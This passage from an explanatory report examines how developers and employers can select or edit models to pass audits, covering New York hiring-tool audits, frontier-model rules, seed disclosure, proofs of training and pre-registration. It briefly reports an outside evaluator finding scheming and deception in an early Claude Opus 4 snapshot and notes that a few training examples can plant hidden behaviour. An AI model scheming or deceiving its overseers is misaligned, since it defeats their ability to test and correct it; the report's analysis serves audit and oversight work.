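If the vendor sells tool B, the published audit shows a ratio of 0.84 and doesn't mention tool A. As in d-hacking, part of B's better score may be luck.

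The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using tool A. But the employer would have good reason to avoid publishing that figure, because a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule and an applicant could cite it in a discrimination case under other laws.

Many tools give applicants a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large difference between groups among the highest scorers, whom the employer is most likely to select. In the next example, the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores.

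| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | – |
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Among the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The audit would report a ratio of 1.00, although men are four times as likely to get an interview. A vendor with several accurate tools could choose one that treats men and women equally at the median, and the required calculation would not show what happens near the top.

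### Who chooses the tool, the data and the auditor

The law places its duties on employers, but most lease their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data and the tool's inner workings. Without that access, an auditor has little chance of learning how many models the vendor trained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

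The employer does not have to publish the tool's version number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024 in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and often could not tell whether a tool had changed in between. If a ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.85, the vendor may have improved the tool, replaced it, or left it alone while the applicants changed.

An employer also has some choice of data. It normally has to use records of real applicants, but these can come from its own hiring alone or from several employers that use the same tool. For example, an employer's own records might show 50 of 100 men and 37 of 100 women selected, a ratio of 0.74, while the pooled records of ten employers show 500 of 1,000 men and 430 of 1,000 women selected, a ratio of 0.86. The employer may rely on the pooled audit as long as it contributes its own records. A reader would see 0.86 and usually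 couldn't work out the employer's own figure.

If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the employer may use test data, which it has to describe. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't differ between groups on average, so the result gives no information about the tool.

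The employer hires the auditor, who must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the employer only has to publish its most recent audit. If it disliked the result, it could pay for another audit with different permitted data and publish that one. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were no longer visible.

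The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a single decision can change a small group's ratio so much. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. With one more selected, the ratio would be 0.90. The summary must still give the size and selection rate of any group whose ratio is left out. The exception is a sensible precaution against noise, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

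### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight in its decisions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two could use the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

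Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated that rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then decided not to publish the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

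This is the clearest sign in the hiring studies that companies filter what the public sees, but it involves selecting audits rather than models. An employer that withholds a bad audit can keep using the same tool, whereas a vendor that picks a different model at least changes the tool applicants face. The interviews do not show how common either practice is.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits from 44 reports, covering the period up to November 2024, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios (23 in the city's worked example). If 2.3% of ratios were low and they occurred independently, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. An employer whose audit has no low ratios may therefore have been partly lucky.

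Many audits also left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and there are 20 more applicants of unknown sex. The reported ratio is 0.8. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1.0.

Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. They think it's unlikely that all the missing people belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The 70% figure measures what the audits fail to rule out, so an auditor should not treat it as an estimate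 of discrimination.

Despite these gaps, one audit firm said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city department responsible had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

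The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to train its staff, handle complaints better and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, as the department has gained money and staff under a new commissioner.

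Better enforcement could make more audits public, correct mistakes in them, and make it riskier to withhold a bad result. But even an employer that fully obeyed the law would not have to disclose which tools its vendor had trained and rejected, and a demonstration would show only the tool in use.

### Which version of a frontier model counts

The survey by Chou and colleagues covers the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but no law written specifically for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A further difficulty for frontier-model laws is that a developer may change a model many times before and after its release.

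The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The documentation must also explain the main design choices and the reasons for them. A developer could use this explanation to describe how it chose among candidate models, but the Act doesn't specifically require a list of the ones it dropped.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, is more specific about versions. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, covering the versions it offers to customers or uses internally and how the versions' risks differ. The company must update the report if later training or new tools seriously weaken its argument that the risks are acceptable. A version that the company trained, tested and deleted would not normally appear in the report.

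The Code requires less testing, including less testing by outsiders, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already had a full assessment. The new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question and knows of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant dangers, apart from a negligible margin of error.

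The last condition is open to the same problem as fairness scores. Suppose a new model's true score on a test of dangerous knowledge is one point higher than the reference model's, and its measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The new model then has a 16% chance of appearing no more dangerous. If the company trains ten such models and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will appear no more dangerous. To interpret that model's result correctly, the AI Office would need to know about the other nine. A company that knew the other nine had all scored higher would also find it hard to claim in good faith that the tenth met the other conditions.

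California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Readers can therefore check whether a company follows its definition, which the company writes itself.

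SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In an extreme case, a company might report that its 21st model passed a test for a catastrophic danger without disclosing that the first 20 failed. A court might find that omission misleading. But the law doesn't require the company to report the number of attempts, so outsiders might not know there were grounds for a case.

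New York's RAISE Act sets safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million. According to GLACIS's *US state AI laws·New York* (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It will therefore add little information before then.

### What companies have said about the versions they tested

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Some have disclosed in these cards that the tested and released versions differed. In its December 2024 card for o1, OpenAI said that outside testers and its own tests of dangerous capabilities had used a near-final version of the model, and that it had released a later one. It said the changes had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers, and judged that the earlier results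 still applied. Readers had to trust OpenAI's judgement that the changes were harmless.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was unusually frank about a version it did not release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic published this advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in later training. The faulty snapshot also gives auditors evidence about the training recipe.

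Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. During those weeks, people were using the model without a public account of its safety tests.

These examples are more than a year old, and each company chose what to disclose. The OpenAI and Anthropic cards name particular checkpoints or snapshots, which helps readers match results to models. Neither card lists all the candidates with their scores, so readers could not calculate how much the final choice improved the results. Anthropic's example also shows why a rule that only counted failures could backfire, since a company that reported an alarming early result might look worse than one that never invited an outsider to test its early models.

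### The proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine frontier developers as whole organizations as well as testing their models. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception by the company that would seriously affect their conclusions.

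| Level | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 and 4 | Not yet feasible |

The auditors would get confidential access to the model's internals, the training process, the company's staff, and records of its computing use and decisions. The computing records could be particularly useful for detecting selection. Suppose a company says that it produced its model with one post-training run of 1,000 processor hours, but its records show 12,000 hours of post-training. The auditor could ask what the other 11,000 hours produced. The company might have used them for failed runs or unrelated research, and interviews with the engineers could help the auditor find out.

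Some of the other recommendations address weaknesses in the New York hiring audits. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would expire when those conditions changed, so a company could not rely on last year's audit after replacing the model.

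Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that regulates the auditors of American public companies. They warn that audits could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. For now, developers can strongly influence when outsiders assess their confidential information, what the assessment covers and whether it is published.

Even an auditor with this access might struggle to reconstruct a search afterward. Engineers can delete checkpoints, and a company may have no record of why it chose one model over another. Computing records would still show that the company had done more training than it described, but not how the deleted models had behaved.

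## Seed disclosure, pre-registration and proof of training

A developer can delete the models it rejects, so an auditor may do better to restrict the search beforehand than to reconstruct it later. Hinns and colleagues take a similar view of cherry-picked explanations. An auditor could start by restricting the developer's choice of seed.

### When the developer settles its seed

Suppose a bank has fixed its data and code, so only the seed can still change its model. The bank wants to refuse a particular applicant, and one seed in 100 produces a model that refuses her and is as accurate as the others.

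| How the bank settles its seed | What it can do | Chance of getting the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names it after training | Try 300 seeds and name one that works | 95% |
| Declares it before the official training run | Try 300 seeds privately and declare one that works | 95% |
| Takes it from a public random value that appears after the bank has fixed its data and code | Train once | 1% |

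If the bank names its seed after training, an auditor may be able to rerun the training and check whether the model was edited, but learns nothing about the other 299 seeds. Declaring the seed earlier helps only if the bank could not have trained any models beforehand, perhaps because it didn't have the data yet. A regulator could also tell every bank to use seed 1, but it would have to fix the other training settings too, because a trivial change to one of them, such as a slightly different learning rate, may alter the model as much as a new seed would.

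A public random value works only if the auditor can be sure that the bank fixed everything else first. The bank can show this with a commitment, which is a short published fingerprint of its data and code that would change if the files did. The files can stay private until the auditor asks for them. The idea goes back at least to Joshua Kroll's 2015 thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*. Chou and colleagues describe Kroll's principle of "procedural regularity" as requiring developers to commit to their procedure before any training or evaluation.

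*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies commitments and public randomness to audit samples. Its protocol, NoCherry, lets an organization support a claim about private data by revealing a random part of it. The organization first registers fingerprints of all the items with several independent servers. A network of computers called a randomness beacon publishes a new random value every three seconds, and a value that appears shortly after the registration determines which items the organization must reveal. Anyone can later check that it revealed the right ones. The same steps could set a training seed.

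The organization could still cheat by drawing more than once. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 items are flawed and it has to reveal 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the flawed items. If the organization secretly registers five versions of the list, perhaps with the items in a different order, the chance that at least one draw misses them all rises to 88%. NoCherry therefore lets each server accept only one registration under a name the auditor has agreed to in advance. The auditor also asks the servers directly what they received, so the organization can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the organization can't start again under another name.

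A bank that registered five versions of its code would similarly raise its chance of refusing the applicant from 1% to about 5%. It could raise the chance much further by searching for data and settings that lead to a refusal with most seeds, and registering those. A public seed stops the bank from choosing the seed, but doesn't prevent this search because the bank still chooses the data and settings.

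### Rerunning a large model

The bank example assumes that the same seed always gives the same model. Chang and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same data in the same order, then repeated the safety training. The table shows how closely pairs of models agreed on which jailbreaks worked.

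| What the two models share | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed made the models only slightly more alike. The two reruns used the same type of processor but correlated at only 0.851, so a change of hardware was not the main cause of the differences between models. Small rounding differences can arise even on a single type of processor, and they grow over a long training run.

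An auditor who retrained such a model from its seed, code and data would therefore get a similar model instead of an exact copy, and couldn't tell whether the differences came from rounding or from editing. A developer that had to use a public seed could also run the same training ten times, get ten different models and keep its favourite. The requirement would restrict this kind of selection only if the training was deterministic, meaning it gave exactly the same result every time.

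Developers can make training deterministic, which *DASH* (2026) describes as increasingly standard in industry, though it can cut training speed by up to 37.9%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic software with minimal loss of performance. DeepSeek wanted it mainly for finding faults and keeping the stages of training consistent, so an auditor could benefit from something a developer already has reason to build. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction of large models a tractable engineering problem. The slowdowns it reports are for running a model, not training one. An early method reduced speed by about 61.5%, and a later version by about 34%.

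Deterministic software usually gives repeatable results only on one type of machine, and an auditor may use another. To address this, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes that the developer calculate with extra precision and record which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so that the auditor can copy those decisions. The method produced exact copies of models with up to 117 million parameters on three types of graphics processor.

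If the auditor's copy doesn't match, the two sides can find the first point of disagreement by comparing fingerprints of their saved checkpoints. They start in the middle of the run and keep halving the part that contains the first mismatch. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only one short stretch of training.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that the training of a larger model can be fully repeatable if its developer plans for this from the start. Their model has 1.6 billion parameters, and the team works at Gensyn, which builds systems for training models across many computers. A seed alone would not have been enough, because different processors turn the same seed into different random numbers. The team wrote software that calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, adds numbers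 in a fixed order, and keeps the training data in the same order however many machines are in use. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record, bit for bit.

A single auditor could not replay the whole run, which has roughly 85,000 steps (400 billion tokens, or word fragments, at about 4.7 million a step). An auditor who checked 300 steps at random would have a 95% chance of finding tampering if the developer had altered 1% of all steps, but only about a 1 in 280 chance if it had altered one. A few training examples can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check different steps until they have covered the entire run.

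Training this way cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimized software. Partly for that reason, the team used far less data than the makers of a comparable open model, and its model scored lower on standard tests. Training also became unstable before the team found a fix. Readers know this because the team reported it. Replaying every step of the released model's training would not have revealed the instability, and it would not reveal 20 other finished models that a less open developer had discarded.

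### Proving a run without showing it

A developer that refuses to give an auditor its data and weights could instead supply a proof of training, which is evidence that particular weights came from a stated training run on stated data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the zero-knowledge version, which keeps the data and weights private, from early measurements by Garg and colleagues to Kaizen, a system designed for training runs with many steps. In another system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on the data, and later answers an auditor's questions about either.

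These proofs are effective against editing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that a proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer swaps in data that the rules don't allow, skips an update or changes a setting. But an accepted proof means only that a valid run exists. Chou and colleagues likewise say that the proof certifies that the computation was possible. If the bank tries 300 seeds and keeps number 217, it can still give a valid proof for number 217.

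The computation needed for a proof doesn't discourage selection either, because the bank has to produce only one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes a step, a run of 1,000 steps would take 50 hours to prove on one processor. Proving the full training of a large language model is still impractical.

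A developer can also prove that a particular answer came from the model it committed to, which would expose a switch after the audit. Xia and colleagues list one system that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute for models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and another, from the vendor Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. The two use different hardware and security settings, so the difference in speed is only a rough measure of progress. Secure hardware is a faster alternative for an auditor who trusts it.

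A valid proof can also mislead if the developer knows some of the audit data before it commits to its model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that many schemes certify a model's result on one audit dataset. The proof doesn't cover how the developer chose its training data, so the result may not hold for new data even if every step of the proof is correct. In one experiment, a model passed an accuracy audit with more than 99% and then scored less than 30% on new cases of the same kind.

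Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict but described audits on public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The cryptography was sound in all of them. The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

### Tests the developer can't know in advance

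The order of events can provide that independence. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose that the auditor first says what it will measure, such as how a model responds to harmful requests. The developer then commits to its weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that commitment. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof covers only the test.

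This method scores texts that the auditor supplies, so it is better suited to checking refusals than to finding deception in long tasks. It also can't show whether the developer chose the model over 300 others before committing to it. As with fairness scores, testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes the part of its result that was due to luck, but it can't detect differences that the questions don't measure.

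Each new audit attempt needs new questions. Luck and colleagues think an audit that reuses its test data is unlikely to be secure if the developer learns much of that data in the process. Writing good new questions is expensive, especially for rare dangers that only a few specialists understand.

Secrecy also prevents the developer from checking whether the hidden questions are fair. Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry largely for this situation. The auditor can commit to its whole set of questions, then use the public random value to select some for outsiders to inspect. If each question has a 10% chance of being selected, the sample will include at least one of 50 bad questions more than 99% of the time. If only one question is bad, the sample will miss it 90% of the time. The auditor has to replace any question revealed this way because it is no longer secret.

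### Registering the plan

Pre-registration goes further than the other methods because it can cover the whole search. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by one American government institute. Around 2000, researchers began declaring in a public registry, before publishing, which outcome would decide whether the treatment had worked.

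| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Trials registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Trials with a significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure of heart or circulatory health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

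Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. They found no increase in comparisons with effective drugs, which would have made a benefit harder to show (60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo). But ordinary medical care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The 12 trials with other positive results are better evidence than the drop from 57% to 8%, because they show how much choice the researchers would have had without registration.

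Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses, such as DNA evidence or an expert's model in a lawsuit. The expert does the analysis once, so writing down the plan first adds little work. A bank could settle the choice among models in advance by committing to train 50 models with seeds from a public random value, keep those within 1% of the best accuracy, use the one with the smallest gap between men and women, and measure that gap again on new applicants. The bank could still search for a fairer model, but it would have no choice left to make once it saw the results.

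Pre-registration can offer less protection in a court case than in a drug trial, where the patients' results don't exist yet when researchers write their plan. The Californian wildfire records that Chou and colleagues used were already available, so an expert could analyse them in many ways, pick the method with the most convenient result and then register it. A court could reduce this risk by making both sides register their plans before it releases the relevant data. Where the data are already public, it could ask a neutral expert to write the plan, or have each side's model predict cases that neither side has seen.

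Pre-registration works less well for a product that keeps changing. Chou and colleagues note that even a product's objectives and the outcomes it predicts may change unexpectedly. If users discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer should fix the problem whether or not the pre-registered plan mentions it. A strict plan would delay that fix, but loosening the plan enough to allow any fix would also let the developer select whichever model passes the audit.

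The developer could instead register a plan for each major release and explain any departure from it. Chang and colleagues did something similar in their jailbreak study, fixing their predictions before each experiment and labelling unpredicted findings as exploratory. An auditor could then focus on the departures, particularly any the developer made after seeing a bad safety result.

### Keeping records of a changing product

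A log of all training runs suits a changing product better than a rigid plan does. Ideally, the developer would record the data, code, seed and purpose before each run and add the results later. If an entry had no results, the auditor could ask what happened, as it would for an abandoned draw in NoCherry. The auditor could also see how many models failed before one passed, which affects how much it should trust that model.

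Fingerprints and dates can prove that nobody altered an entry, but not that the developer entered every run. NoCherry has the same limit, since it can show only that a sample was drawn fairly from the data its owner registered. For a large language model, the auditor could look for missing runs by comparing the log with records of computing use, as Brundage and colleagues' proposal for deeper audits would allow. This is less promising for a small credit model, because an extra run uses so little computing power that the records might not show it.

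The auditor could also ask for several models from the same recipe and judge their average. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the error in a recipe's failure rate from about 3.4 percentage points to about 2. With averaging, the developer wouldn't benefit from one lucky seed, provided that it can't choose which runs to include.

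However, customers use one model, not the average of three. The developer could still release the one it preferred, so the auditor would have to test that model too. The extra runs are also expensive. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it from 3.4 points to 1 would take about 12 runs.

Keeping a dated copy of each released model helps settle disputes over its decisions. Suppose an insurer's model rejects a claim in March and the customer sues in October. If nobody had kept the March version, the insurer could train new models until one agreed with the rejection, then present that model as independent support. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions and that courts judge a decision by the model that made it. If the insurer had published a fingerprint of the model in March, others could check that its copy hadn't been altered since.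 Neither the copy nor the fingerprint would show whether the insurer had selected the March model from several candidates, but in March it probably didn't know who would sue.

Chou and colleagues also suggest that companies use public, versioned, general-purpose models, because these have fewer settings to choose from. In their experiments, one such model, TabPFN, had 16 to 144 combinations of settings, depending on the dataset, while the larger search tried 450 for each of the other types of model. A company would still have some choice, and a general-purpose model may not suit every task.

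The last table compares the remedies, assuming the auditor can carry out each check in full. "Switching" means showing the auditor a different model from the one customers use.

| Remedy | Against selection | Against editing | Against switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the seed after training | No | Yes, if the auditor can rerun the training exactly | No |
| Taking the seed from a later public random value | Removes the choice of seed if training is deterministic, but not the choice of recipe | Yes, if the auditor can rerun the training exactly | No |
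| Exact replay or proof of training | No | Yes | Only with proof that customers get the same model |
| Pre-registration | Yes, if the plan leaves no choice and the developer hasn't already tried it out | Yes, with the code and data | No |
| Log of all training runs | Yes, if it is complete | Only if the auditor can also replay the run | No |
| Average over several seeds | Removes the benefit of one lucky score, but not the choice of which model to release | No | No |
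| New test after the developer commits to its model | Removes luck, but misses behaviour outside the test | Only if the edit affects the test | Only with proof that customers get the same model |
| Dated model versions | Prevents a new choice after a dispute begins | Reveals edits made after the date | Yes, if reliable records show which version made each decision |
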